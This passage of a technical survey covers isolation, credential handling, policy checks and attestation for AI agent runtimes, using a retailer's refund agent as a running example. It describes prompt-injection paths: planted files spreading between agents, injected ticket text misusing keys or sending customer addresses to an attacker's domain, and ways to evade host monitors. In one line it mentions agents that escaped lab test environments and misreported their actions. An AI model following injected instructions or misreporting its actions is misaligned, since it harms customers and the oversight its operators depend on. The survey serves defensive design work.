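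Amazon's example is a team of specialized agents that work on the same code, tests and documentation. Sharing a folder saves them from passing every file through a network call, but it also makes it easy for text planted by an attacker to spread between them. If the agent that reads outside bug reports is hijacked, it can leave instructions in a file that the testing agent opens next. Under the 14-day limit, such a file can do harm for up to 42 times as long as under the standard eight-hour limit.

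Cost may influence the choice as much as security does. An eCorpIT analysis cited by InfoQ puts the break-even point at about 24% sustained processor use, before discounts. Below that level, microVMs tend to be cheaper because Amazon charges for them by use. A refund agent spends most of its time waiting for the model and other services, so the stronger separation would probably also cost the retailer less. Companies with busy, long-running agents have a financial reason to move them onto shared servers. They can keep some of the protection by using microVMs for agents that read outside material and sending only the heavy work to Instances.

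### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's hosted agents, part of its Azure Foundry service, resemble AgentCore's standard sessions. Each session gets a virtual machine, and InfoQ reports that the service restores the agent's home folder and files after an idle period. This creates the same risk that harmful files will remain after the machine is gone.

Google's Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes component, lets the operator choose how agents are isolated, so an agent running in it may have either gVisor or a microVM. Google's own cloud version uses gVisor, according to InfoQ. Kata Containers, the project behind the microVMs in Red Hat's test, says Agent Sandbox's designers wanted to support several kinds of isolation from the beginning and chose gVisor and Kata because both were popular. A company can therefore move an agent that runs riskier code from gVisor to a microVM without changing its management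 tools.

### Tanzu's Buildpacks and resource limits

Broadcom's Tanzu focuses more on what goes into the sandbox. With a Dockerfile, each development team chooses the operating-system files and libraries in its image and has to rebuild the image when one of them needs a patch. Buildpacks move that work to the platform. The developer supplies source code, and a buildpack detects the language, adds a supported version of its runtime and the required libraries, and assembles the image. If Python has a flaw, for example, operators can update one buildpack and rebuild every agent that uses it.

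This approach addresses the risk that an AgentCore customer might forget to update an old library. It gives attackers less time to exploit a known flaw, and it gives operators a consistent record of what each agent contains. It does not fix mistakes in the agent's own code or cover packages that the agent downloads after it starts. The latter gap is one reason to combine Buildpacks with network rules.

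Operators also have to patch the kernel separately from the images. Cloud Foundry, the open-source system from which VMware developed Tanzu's application runtime, runs applications in containers, and containers on the same virtual machine share that machine's kernel. A buyer should ask Broadcom whether its agent sandbox adds another boundary, and whether agents from different departments ever run on the same virtual machine.

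Tanzu also protects agents from each other with preset resource limits. If the refund agent's script gets stuck and keeps requesting memory, the kernel stops it when it reaches its quota, and the other agents keep running. Without a limit, the script could slow down or crash the other programs on the machine.

An agent that asks the model the same question 10,000 times in a loop, however, uses little memory or processor time on Tanzu's machines, because the model runs elsewhere. The loop could run up a large bill while staying well below the container's limits on memory and processing. Broadcom's quotas on model use address this case, and the retailer would need to set them in addition to those limits.

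### NVIDIA Sentry and a compromised host

All these boundaries depend on software that runs on the same machine as the agent. An attacker who gains control of the host's kernel or virtualization software can switch off the rules and falsify the logs. NVIDIA's Sentry puts a second set of controls on separate hardware.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and memory. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two main components. DOCA Tower is a gateway that decrypts the agent's network traffic and checks each request against the company's rules. DOCA Argus examines the host's memory. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent's machine can reach the model only through the card.

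Argus doesn't need a monitoring program on the host, where an attacker could disable it. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that the card reads selected parts of the host's memory directly to identify which programs are running. Sentry can then compare those programs with a list of approved software. NVIDIA has a recent reason to prefer this to asking the agent, since some of the agents that broke out of AI labs' test environments misreported what they had done.

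Suppose an attacker plants a kernel exploit in a package that one of the retailer's coding agents installs. The exploit takes over the host and disables OpenShell's supervisor, which removes the network rules on the host. Traffic to the model still has to leave through the BlueField card, which the attacker doesn't control. Tower keeps applying its own rules, and Argus may detect an unapproved program in memory. Sentry can then quarantine the agent, and investigators can still use the records on the card even if the attacker erases the host's logs.

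The card can't undo anything an attacker did on the host before Sentry reacted, such as reading customer records in memory or damaging files on the disk. Cutting off the model stops an agent from planning its next step, but a script the agent has already started can keep running. The quarantine must also block the host's other connections, or the script could still send data out.

Reading memory from outside has a further weakness. Argus infers what is running from data that the host's kernel maintains, and an attacker who controls the kernel can alter that data, for instance by removing a malicious program from the list of running ones. NVIDIA says that Argus stays invisible to attackers even on a compromised system, which makes it harder to evade but doesn't protect the kernel's data. Sentry also compares the memory with network traffic, so it can still spot the intrusion if the hidden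 program sends data.

NVIDIA says security software on its BlueField-4 card detects threats up to 1,000 times as fast as software-only tools that also install nothing on the host, and enforces access rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. It gives no error rates with these figures. Moving the checks to the card leaves the host's processors free for the agents.

According to LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), however, NVIDIA's reference architecture currently appears to involve substantial cost and management effort. A bank with its own data center and hundreds of agents may find that acceptable. The retailer, whose one agent doesn't need to run scripts, would probably gain more from a microVM and a short list of permitted addresses.

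## How the platforms limit what an agent can reach and do

Isolation keeps an agent's code away from the rest of the machine, but the refund agent still needs to reach the order database, the payment service and the email system. A microVM doesn't stop it from sending a fraudulent refund through the same connection as a correct one. Runtime platforms therefore add controls based on who makes a request, where it goes and what it contains.

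### Identity and inherited permissions

A company can give two agents different permissions only if its software can tell them apart. Agyn, an open-source platform that runs agents on Kubernetes, gives each running agent its own digital certificate. The platform creates this identity when it starts an agent and deletes it when the agent stops (Benkovich and Valkov, *Agyn*, 2026). The certificate identifies the caller before any application code runs. Agyn's gateway then passes the identity to the services behind it, and rules restrict each agent to the services it needs.

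A certificate identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. AgentCore can get that person's identity from a signed token issued by the company's login system or from a plain user ID attached to the request. It checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry, but accepts the user ID without checking it. If the retailer's software copies that ID from what a customer's browser sends, one customer can pass as another. AWS recommends signed tokens for production and tells companies to block plain user IDs where they don't need them.

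Once the platform has identified the user, it can limit the agent to that user's permissions. AWS separates credentials that a user delegates to an agent from those the agent holds when it works alone. AWS also says that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can call the agent. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to see payroll records could get them by asking a payroll agent.

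The refund agent acts under its own identity, because customers can't issue refunds and so have no such permission for it to inherit. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, lets a rule name the user it applies to. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John can process refunds, and another version for a user called "refund-agent". If the retailer uses the second version, every ticket produces a request from the same user, so the rule can't distinguish one customer's ticket from another's.

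### Three places to keep a credential

The agent also needs the payment service's key, and platforms differ in how much of it they expose to the agent's code.

OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder string instead of the real key. As NVIDIA's *Providers* explains, the agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the supervisor swaps in the real key just before forwarding the request. The supervisor first checks that the network policy allows the program and the destination, and separately that the key belongs to that host, port and path. If the agent sends the placeholder to an approved address that the key doesn't belong to, the supervisor refuses the request.

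OpenShell now ties keys to destinations, but in May 2026 NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed this restriction as future work. At that time, injected text could have told an agent to send its placeholder to a different approved service, and OpenShell could have handed that service the real key. A smaller gap remains because the supervisor does not rewrite responses, so if an outside service repeats the key in its reply, the agent will see it.

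Agyn runs each tool server in its own container beside the agent's, with separate files and processes, and gives a secret only to the container that needs it. For example, when the agent calls the payment tool to issue a refund, the tool supplies the key, so neither a hijacked agent nor the email tool can read it. But the payment tool holds the real key while it handles text from outside, so an attacker who takes over that tool gets it.

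Benkovich and Valkov, who both work for the company behind Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials, but they report no attack tests. In their comparison of five platforms, which leaves out OpenShell, only Agyn gets the top rating for credential isolation. The symbol they give AgentCore can mean either that support is partial or that they did not know.

The AgentCore Identity service manages keys for outside services such as Slack, to keep them out of the agent's code and logs. Credentials for Amazon's own services come instead from the agent's execution role, which any code in the microVM can use. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* urges particular care where a model can generate arbitrary code. Its sample role can only read and write files in one storage bucket, so someone who stole its credentials could damage that bucket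 but reach nothing else. If the retailer's role can also run the function that pays refunds, the agent's code can call that function directly and skip any check at the gateway.

| Design | What the agent's code can read | What an attacker has to control to get the real credential |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's supervisor | A placeholder | The supervisor |
| Agyn's tool containers | Nothing | The tool that uses the key |
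| AgentCore's execution role | The temporary credentials themselves | Any code in the agent's microVM |

OpenShell's design exposes the least, as long as the supervisor can read the traffic. The supervisor can't insert a key into a connection it forwards without decrypting, or into one that doesn't use HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web requests. In all three designs, a hijacked agent can still use its access to request a harmful refund, so the retailer also needs rules about the requests themselves.

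### From permitted addresses to permitted requests

OpenShell blocks network access by default. An operator lists the permitted destinations by host and port, along with the programs that may contact each one. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor fingerprints a program's file the first time the program connects and refuses later connections if the file has changed. These controls can stop a malicious package from using its own program to reach a payment service, but they don't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent is still the approved program.

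OpenShell always blocks the address range that cloud machines commonly use to hand out role credentials, and operators can't open it. An agent therefore can't fetch those credentials by making a web request there.

For each permitted destination, the operator also chooses how much of the traffic the supervisor inspects. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes the options. If the operator names no protocol, the supervisor checks the host, port and program, then passes the traffic through without reading it. If the operator selects REST, a common style of web request, the supervisor also checks each request's method, path and query. The retailer could then let the agent read orders and create refunds but not delete anything, and it could add deny rules that override the rules allowing access.

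These rules may still block nothing, because the default setting in June 2026 was "audit", under which the supervisor logs a forbidden request and forwards it anyway. NVIDIA advises operators to start in this mode, check that the rules match real traffic, and then switch to "enforce". The switch is easy to miss. One of NVIDIA's own sample policies specifies read-only access to GitHub and to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, but turns on enforcement only for GitHub. Under the June default, OpenShell would log an attempt to publish a package on npm and let it through.

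A REST rule also can't enforce the $100 limit if the amount is in the request body, because the rule covers only the method, path and query. AgentCore's policy service can read the amount, since it checks the parameters of each tool call at the gateway. The gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives the example of a rule that allows a refund tool to issue only refunds below $1,000. A developer can write the rule in Cedar, or describe it in English and have Amazon's software translate it into Cedar.

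Such rules need careful checking. In the example about John, AWS states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would not get the money. A rule that was too loose could let the agent pay too much.

### Hiding tools and asking people

Tool filtering removes actions before the model can choose them. VMware lets operators enable or disable tools with patterns that match their names, and its gateway hides disabled tools from agents. If the payment service's MCP server also offers tools for changing bank details and cancelling orders, the retailer can hide both. The refund tool stays visible, so the retailer still needs a rule on refund amounts.

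Filtering tools by name works best as a list of permitted tools. If the retailer disables every tool with "bank" in its name and the payment company later adds one called "change_payee", the filter won't block it, and the agent gains a way to redirect money. A list that enables only the refund tool would keep the new tool hidden.

The platforms can let a person decide on actions that are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. VMware plans three settings for its pre-built agent: always deny, always allow, and request before taking action. OpenShell already blocks unlisted addresses and shows them to an operator. An optional feature called Policy Advisor, off by default, also lets the agent propose a rule.

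NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can propose a rule after a request is refused. The agent receives details such as the host, method and path, and can then draft a narrow rule, for example one that permits reading a single courier's tracking page. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft, and the agent can use the reason for a rejection to revise it. NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as supporting context.

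Approving an OpenShell rule covers every later request that matches it, whereas VMware's planned setting would ask for approval before an action. If the retailer issues 400 refunds a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. The retailer could reduce this time by requiring approval only for refunds above $50, but then only the automatic rules would guard against smaller mistakes.

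### Audit logs

Audit logs help a company find out what happened and correct its rules. VMware's gateway records each agent's tool calls, the prompts, and the resources it read. When a command runs inside an AgentCore session, AWS records the caller, time and network address in one log and the command itself in another. Investigators match the two by request ID.

OpenShell writes a one-line summary of each event, which in NVIDIA's samples gives the time, program, destination, decision and matching policy. NVIDIA says these summaries are always on and that the gateway also logs decisions on proposed rules. Companies can export fuller records to their security software, but NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes the collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history". A bank that has to prove what its agent did may need a stronger guarantee.

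Logging may also cost extra. Docker's *Audit logging* describes logs for Docker's own sandboxes that record who triggered each decision, when, under which rule and with what result. These logs require a separate paid subscription, and logging stops if the company doesn't enforce a central policy.

### A correct refund from request to log

Suppose the retailer runs the agent on OpenShell with enforcement turned on, and has written a small service to check the $100 limit. A customer reports that a $40 lamp arrived broken, and the model requests a refund. NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* describes the steps OpenShell follows, in order, to handle such a request.

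1. **Identity.** The harness sends a request to the payment service, with a placeholder where the key belongs. The supervisor identifies the program that sent it and confirms that this program may contact that host and port.
2. **Policy decision.** The supervisor decrypts the request and finds a POST, the method for creating something, addressed to the refunds path. A rule permits it.
3. **The retailer's own check.** The supervisor passes the body to the checking service, which reads the amount and approves it because $40 is below $100. If the service crashes or takes longer than its time limit, half a second by default, the supervisor refuses the request.
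4. **Credential.** The supervisor confirms that the key belongs to this destination and replaces the placeholder with it. The checking service never sees the key because its work is already done.
5. **Call.** The supervisor forwards the request. The payment service refunds $40 and sends a confirmation back to the agent.
6. **Log entry.** OpenShell records that the program made an allowed request to the payment service, and it records the checking service's decision separately.

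OpenShell lets a checking service alter a request as well as approve it. If the service rewrites the body of an MCP call, the supervisor checks the new version against the policy before it goes any further, so the rewrite can't add a forbidden action.

The payment service identifies the requester only by the retailer's key, which doesn't show whether the refund agent, another program or an employee made the request. To trace a disputed refund to a particular ticket, the retailer has to match the payment service's records with its own.

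### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose the customer's order is 12364, but the model requests a refund for 12346, which belongs to someone else. The same program contacts the same service, using the same method and path. The amount is still $40, so the checking service approves the refund. The supervisor inserts the correct key, the payment service refunds the wrong person, and the log records the request as allowed. An attacker could produce the same result by getting the agent to refund an order the attacker chose.

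Amazon's sample rule for AgentCore would not catch the mistake either. In the tutorial, the refund tool's only input is the amount, so the rule has no customer or order to check. A fuller AWS example includes an order number and a reason, but AWS expects the $750 request in it to fail because of the amount. A Cedar rule could read the order number, but AgentCore decides based on the caller, the tool, the gateway and the details in the request, and doesn't look up who placed the order.

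The retailer has to supply that fact itself. Its refund tool could accept a ticket number instead of an order number, and ordinary code could then find the order linked to the ticket. The model couldn't then name a stranger's order, as long as the harness fills in the ticket number and the model can't change it. Alternatively, the retailer could keep the order number and have AgentCore run the retailer's own code on each request at the gateway. That code would look up the order and refuse the refund if the order belonged to anyone other than the person who opened the ticket.

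Both solutions use the retailer's database and its definition of a valid refund. Stopping duplicate refunds or large numbers of small ones takes the same kind of work, because it requires code that tracks past refunds.

### When one agent calls another

The retailer might divide the job among several agents. Agent A reads the ticket and asks agent B to check the order, and B asks agent C to issue the refund. C, or the payment tool it calls, must then determine who authorized the request.

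In many current systems, only B's permissions count. Red Hat describes agents that log in with a fixed ID and password and pass on nothing about the user. C may then do anything B is allowed to request, even if the user who started the chain had no right to it.

Red Hat creates its narrow, short-lived credentials through token exchange, an existing feature of the OAuth login standard. Before calling C, B exchanges the token it received at the company's identity provider for a new one that works only for C. The new token names the original user as its subject and B as the "actor", so C can see that B is acting for that user, within stated limits. If B reused the user's token, C would see only the user, and the log would not show B's part.

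Red Hat published this design as work on emerging technology, with sample code, not as a supported product. It also assumes a user whose rights can pass down the chain. In the retailer's case, the token's subject would probably be a service account for customer support, and it would not show which customer opened the ticket unless the retailer added that information.

If an attacker hijacks A a minute after it delegates the job, B and C still have valid tokens. Red Hat wants tokens checked for expiry and revocation on every call, but a revocation check only helps once someone has revoked the token. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes changing what C may do even while its credentials remain valid.

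Their model separates the most that C could ever do, its delegated authority *D*, from what it may do at this moment, its effective authority *E*. Each delegation passes on a set of permitted actions, and *D* can contain only actions that appear in every set along the chain:

*D*(C) ⊆ *S*(user→A) ∩ *S*(A→B) ∩ *S*(B→C)

If the user lets agent A refund up to $100, A lets agent B refund up to $60, and B tries to give agent C a limit of $500, C can refund at most $60. The model then removes any actions that current security reports rule out. This step can reduce an agent's delegated permissions but never add to them.

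For each request, software outside the agents first verifies C's identity and the chain behind it, and refuses anything beyond *D*. It then selects the earlier agents whose condition matters for this action and reads the latest reports about them. If the current restrictions still permit the action, the enforcement point in front of the tool lets it through. Khan and Syed work through several cases in which C starts with permission to read and write:

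| Situation | What C may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read and write |
| A monitor reports that A is degraded | Read only |
| The report on A needed for writing is missing or out of date | No writing |
| A monitor reports that C has taken in untrusted input | No writing in this chain; other chains continue as before |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | Read and write |

Reports also affect agents further up the chain. Under the model, if C takes in hostile text, the system rechecks what B may do on this task, while B's unrelated tasks continue. The affected chain can enter a "jail" mode that permits only a few harmless actions. Jail mode only changes permissions, so the company still needs a sandbox to confine the code.

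Khan and Syed derive these results from rules they chose, and they report no experiments. The design depends on a separate monitor to detect that an agent has gone wrong, and the design can't reverse a refund the payment service has already made. The retailer would also have to decide what counts as a warning. Every ticket is text from an outsider, so a monitor that reported all untrusted input would block every refund, while one that reported only obvious attacks would miss subtle ones.

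Red Hat's tokens could supply part of the record that Agent-ZTA needs, since they show who is acting for whom. For a chain of three short-lived agents, narrow tokens that expire within minutes may be enough. Agent-ZTA is more useful when a chain runs for hours and a company can't wait for the tokens to expire.

### What Amazon leaves to the customer

AWS is responsible for the infrastructure, the isolation between microVMs, the network and the patching described earlier. Customers' responsibilities include their agents' code and access permissions. Four of their tasks are directly relevant to the refund agent.

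The retailer has to match sessions to users. It can also limit how many sessions each customer may open, which would slow down someone who floods the agent with tickets.

A retailer that moves a prototype into production has to replace the permissions that Amazon's command-line tool created during development, which otherwise carry over. These permissions grant broad access so that developers can get an agent running quickly, and AWS says not to use them in production.

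AWS also makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. The retailer can screen text at the gateway with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filtering service, but it has no sure way to stop a model from following instructions in a ticket. It can reduce the number of attacks that get through and use permissions to limit the damage.

Finally, the retailer must prevent traffic from bypassing the gateway. The gateway's rules and filters don't apply to programs that call the agent directly, so AWS explains how to make the agent accept calls only from the gateway. The payment function must also reject direct requests from the agent's execution role.

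The customer's share of the security work changes with the longer-running Instances option. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the data then stays in the customer's account, and the agents run with the execution role's permissions. Amazon's ready-made harness does not reduce the customer's work, since AWS says it adds no security layer between the caller and the microVM.

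### What "secure by default" covers

Vendors call a platform secure by default when a new agent can reach nothing until someone grants access. OpenShell and AgentCore's policy service both deny access by default. But an agent needs access to do work such as issuing refunds, so its security in production also depends on what happens after an operator opens the first connection.

| Setting | Default or starting point | What the operator still has to do |
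|---|---|---|
| OpenShell: outbound connections | Blocked | List each destination and program |
| OpenShell: requests to a permitted destination | Not inspected | Choose a protocol |
| OpenShell: requests that break a rule | Logged and forwarded, as of June 2026 | Switch from "audit" to "enforce" |
| OpenShell: failure of a checking service | Request refused | Nothing |
| AgentCore: tool calls under a policy | Refused unless a rule permits them | Write the rules and attach the policy in enforcing mode |
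| AgentCore: permissions from the command-line tool | Broad | Replace them before production |
| AgentCore: link between sessions and users | Not checked | Build it into the company's own software |

The retailer has to write some of these rules itself, because only it knows its refund limit and which orders belong to which customer. But the vendors could set stricter defaults. Amazon could generate narrower permissions, and NVIDIA could block forbidden requests from the start. Stricter defaults would cause more failures during setup, when rules are often incomplete, but operators would notice and fix those failures, whereas they may never notice that a rule in audit mode blocks nothing.

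Amazon's refund tutorial has a similar weakness. Its gateway doesn't check who is calling, which AWS says keeps the example simple, and the refund rule applies to any caller. Anyone who finds the gateway's address could therefore request refunds below $1,000. AWS tells customers to add a login check in production, but a developer who copies the example has to remember to add it.

VMware's version of deny by default depends on who can create a service binding. At Explore 2026, VMware said that "developers, or agents" can find approved services in Tanzu's catalog and connect to them with a single command. If the retailer lets agents create these bindings, the refund agent can give itself access to any service the catalog offers it.

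NVIDIA's policy prover is a partial safeguard against rules that grant too much. The prover, which NVIDIA (2026) lists among OpenShell's four main components, checks whether a policy stays within a limit the company has set. As of May 2026, however, OpenShell did not run the prover automatically when it started a sandbox, so operators also had to remember to run it.

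## What can be proved in advance: formal policy checks and hardware attestation

NVIDIA built OpenShell's policy prover to find rules that grant too much access before an agent can use them. Ordinary tests, which check that a policy refuses a list of forbidden requests, can miss such rules because they only cover requests that somebody thought of, and a single wildcard can permit an unlimited number of others. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announced a checker for policies written in the Common Expression Language, adds that an agent asked to write a policy may fit it to the existing tests and then "fail spectacularly in production".

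### Checking one set against another

For a mathematical check, a policy is a set *P* of permitted combinations of agent, action and resource. One member of *P* might be "the refund agent may create a refund at the payment service". The operator writes a second set, the boundary *B*, which contains every combination the company is willing to permit. The policy is acceptable if *P* lies inside *B*, which is true exactly when no combination *x* satisfies

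*x* ∈ *P* and *x* ∉ *B*

The security team can set *B* once. Developers can then change *P* as often as they like, provided each new version passes the check.

NVIDIA and Google both use Z3, an automated theorem prover, for their checks. Z3 treats each part of a request, such as the host or the path, as an unknown, and each rule as a constraint on those unknowns. A wildcard becomes a pattern that the host's name must match. Z3 then searches for values that satisfy the constraints of *P* and fall outside *B*, without trying requests one at a time.

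If Z3 finds values that satisfy the constraints, it returns them as a counterexample, a specific request that the policy *P* permits and the boundary *B* doesn't. If it shows that the constraints contradict each other, no such request exists, and *P* lies inside *B* for every request the model can describe. Z3 may also return "unknown", which a cautious system has to treat as a refusal.

Formal policy checking is older than AI agents. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) links NVIDIA's prover to earlier work at AWS on policies for servers, user permissions and storage.

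### A wildcard in the refund agent's policy

Suppose the retailer adds a connector that lets the refund agent ask a courier about lost parcels. The security team adds that courier to the boundary. The developer expects to add more couriers later, so they write a wildcard instead of the courier's address.

| Where the agent may send data | Boundary *B* | New policy *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Refunds path only | Refunds path only |
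| Email service | Sending path only | Sending path only |
| Courier | track.courier.example | Any host |

The solver looks for a host that matches "any host" but isn't one of the three in *B*. It might return a request from the refund agent to a.example. Any other domain outside the list would also be a counterexample, including one an attacker had just registered. The agent can read customers' addresses in the order records, so injected text could make it send those addresses to the attacker's domain. Once the developer replaces the wildcard with the courier's hostname, the solver finds no counterexample.

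The solver has no information about customers' addresses. It detects the leak only because the destination lies outside *B*. If the agent sent the courier 10,000 addresses unrelated to lost parcels, the check would still pass, because every request would go to a permitted host.

### What NVIDIA's prover checks

OpenShell's first built-in prover, from April 2026, asked whether data could leave a sandbox and whether an agent could write where the operator meant it only to read. By June, the prover also examined every rule proposed through Policy Advisor, the feature that lets an agent request more access. NVIDIA lists four findings that it can return:

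| Finding | What the proposed rule would do |
|---|---|
| Link-local reach | Let the agent contact the addresses where cloud machines hand out credentials |
| Inspection bypass | Let a program whose traffic the supervisor can't inspect reach a host for which OpenShell holds a key |
| Credential reach expansion | Let a program use a key at a host and port it could not reach before |
| Capability expansion | Add a type of request, such as a write, at a host the program already reaches with a key |

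By default, a person decides on every proposal. In an optional automatic mode, OpenShell approves any proposal that produces no findings, which NVIDIA calls "provably safe under the model".

A May demonstration shows both outcomes (zredlined, Watson's username, 2026, *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*). A coding agent first asked to read a public file on GitHub, and OpenShell approved the rule in about a second because it held no key for that host. The agent then asked to write a file using a GitHub key. The prover reported a credential reach expansion, and OpenShell held the request for review. The demonstration script approved that request automatically, so the run shows that the prover can sort proposals but doesn't test how well people judge the ones held for review.

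"Safe" has a narrow meaning here, since three of the four findings concern stored keys. Suppose a hostile ticket gets the refund agent to propose sending data to the attacker's domain. Under the documented rules, none of the findings would apply because the retailer has no key for that domain, and automatic mode would approve the proposal. NVIDIA warns in its security guidance that each allowed endpoint is "a potential data exfiltration path". A boundary check would catch this proposal because the domain is outside *B*.

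NVIDIA had a boundary check in draft that June. zredlined (2026) marked the code "not merge-ready" in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*. NVIDIA now lists the function among OpenShell's features on its product page and says it includes permissions that come from connected services.

The draft's usefulness depends heavily on which properties of a request it models. OpenShell's research plan lists 12, including the MCP tool being called, but the draft covers six: the program, host, port, type of connection, method and path. If a policy uses anything else, such as limits on MCP tools or query parameters, the check returns "Unsupported", and the software that called it must refuse the change. A retailer whose payment service is an MCP server could not have used the draft to confirm that its agent can issue refunds but not change bank details.

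The draft also rejects policies with deny rules. Suppose *B* permits every request to a service except those to its administration pages. A model that ignored the exception would treat *B* as permitting those requests too, so a policy that opened the administration pages would appear to permit nothing beyond *B*. Rejecting policies with deny rules avoids this false proof, but leaves operators to check them themselves.

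A policy can lie inside *B* and still grant more than the task requires. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a walkthrough of the draft, therefore scores how much each change adds to the current policy. A request to read one more issue in a software project scores 1 point, while a request to read everything in all of NVIDIA's projects scores 7 and would go to a person under a strict budget of 1 point. Z3 proves that a change adds access, but the points are the developers' estimate of how risky each kind of addition is.

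### What Cedar adds

Whether a solver can always reach an answer depends partly on the policy language. Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, the language behind AgentCore's policy service, partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always finishes with a correct yes or no. No such procedure can exist for policies written in a general-purpose language with unrestricted loops.

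Comparing policies could have caught the error in AWS's refund example. If someone writes the stated requirement as a second policy, a comparison returns $500, the only amount on which the two disagree. But if the same developer writes both policies and misreads the requirement the same way each time, the comparison will find nothing.

A proof about a rule on amounts still holds when the agent refunds the wrong customer's order, because the rule doesn't check who placed it. Raman presents temporal policies as a later step for OpenShell. These policies cover the sequence of events, so they might help with duplicate refunds.

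### Combining policies without adding permissions

An agent in a large company may be subject to policies from the platform, its team, its user and the agent that called it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), by Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, defines how to combine policies so that the result can never be looser than any of them. Another option is to check the combined result against a boundary.

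The algebra takes the strictest security level, the tools that every policy permits, and the smallest budget. For two policies with security levels *s*, tool sets *T* and budgets *b*, the result is

*s* = *s*₁ ⊔ *s*₂,  *T* = *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂,  *b* = min(*b*₁, *b*₂)

where ⊔ gives the least strict level that is at least as strict as both. Suppose the retailer's platform lets agents look up orders, issue refunds and send emails, while the support team's policy covers refunds, emails and cancellations. The combined policy permits refunds and emails. Adding lookups would break the team's policy, and adding cancellations would break the platform's. Removing refunds or emails would take away something that both allow. The result is therefore the least restrictive policy that satisfies both, which is the property Tripathi and colleagues claim for the algebra in general.

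They assume the platform has already established who is calling and what basic access the caller has. The guarantee also depends on the input policies. If the platform's policy and the team's policy both let the agent contact any host, the combined policy does too.

In the evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of policy violations, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The guarantee covers how restrictions combine, but a running system can still miss actions its rules should stop, as this one did with the other 5.2% of violations.

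### From the rules to the running software

A proof about a policy assumes that the enforcement software interprets the rules as the model does. In an OpenShell path, one asterisk stands for a single segment and two stand for any number. If a bug made the supervisor treat one asterisk as two, the proof would still be correct for the written policy, but the agent could reach pages that the policy doesn't cover. The supervisor's audit mode also forwards forbidden requests, so a model that omits this setting would describe protection that isn't enforced in that mode.

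Engineers can also check the design of the enforcement system. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that compiles company policy into a grammar and prevents the language model from producing any action outside it. Sharma wrote a simplified model of the system in TLA+, a language for specifying software designs. A program that explored the model's possible states found 324 distinct states, none of which allowed a forbidden action.

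This result rules out some design errors, such as a harmful sequence of policy updates, but only in the simplified model. A real deployment has far more states, and its code may contain errors that the model leaves out. The system's sub-millisecond enforcement delay is a design target that Sharma has not yet tested on production hardware.

### How attestation works

Even if the retailer has checked its policy and enforcement software, it still has to know that its rented server is running them. A cloud administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could replace the supervisor with a version that ignores the rules. Hardware attestation lets the retailer detect such a replacement remotely. It usually works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud operator can't read it.

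1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing any part of that software changes the fingerprint.
2. The retailer sends the machine a random number and asks for a report.
3. The processor puts the fingerprint and the random number in the report and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
4. The retailer verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificates. It checks the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.
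5. If everything matches, the retailer sends the payment key to the machine through an encrypted connection tied to the report.

If an intruder has modified the supervisor, the fingerprint doesn't match at step 4, and the retailer withholds the key. But attestation doesn't show that the approved version is free of bugs, so a supervisor approved with the asterisk bug still has the expected fingerprint on every server.

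Commercial versions for agents are at an early stage. Red Hat offers a technology preview of containers that use NVIDIA's confidential computing hardware and are meant to protect an agent even if an attacker has breached another one.

### Attested agents in the cloud

The simplest design would give every agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of this design in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. In a simulation of 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over 12 hours, half of the tasks waited at least 1.8 seconds to start, about twice as long as with containers. The slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds, more than 22 times as long as with containers.

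The Omega system runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that the processor enforces. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The software that starts agents and checks their actions against policy runs at the next level, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest. A hijacked agent therefore can't alter the software that checks it. Omega also uses graphics processors with protected memory, because an ordinary confidential virtual machine leaves the model's weights and working data on the graphics processor exposed to the cloud operator.

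An agent's behavior depends on its model as well as its code, so Omega's attestation also covers the model and any adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model for a particular job. Checking all of this for every action would be slow, so Omega measures the hardware and platform once and reuses the result. Each new report then only has to cover the parts that change, such as the agent's own software. Sharma's design instead repeats the attestation at fixed intervals, every 60 seconds in a healthcare example, because each check takes 200 milliseconds or more.

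Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performs as well as deployments without confidential computing. Messages between agents in the same confidential machine also arrive more than ten times as fast as messages between separate machines, because the agents can share memory. The savings would matter most to a company that starts thousands of short-lived agents. The retailer could keep a single confidential machine running and wait 18 seconds once.

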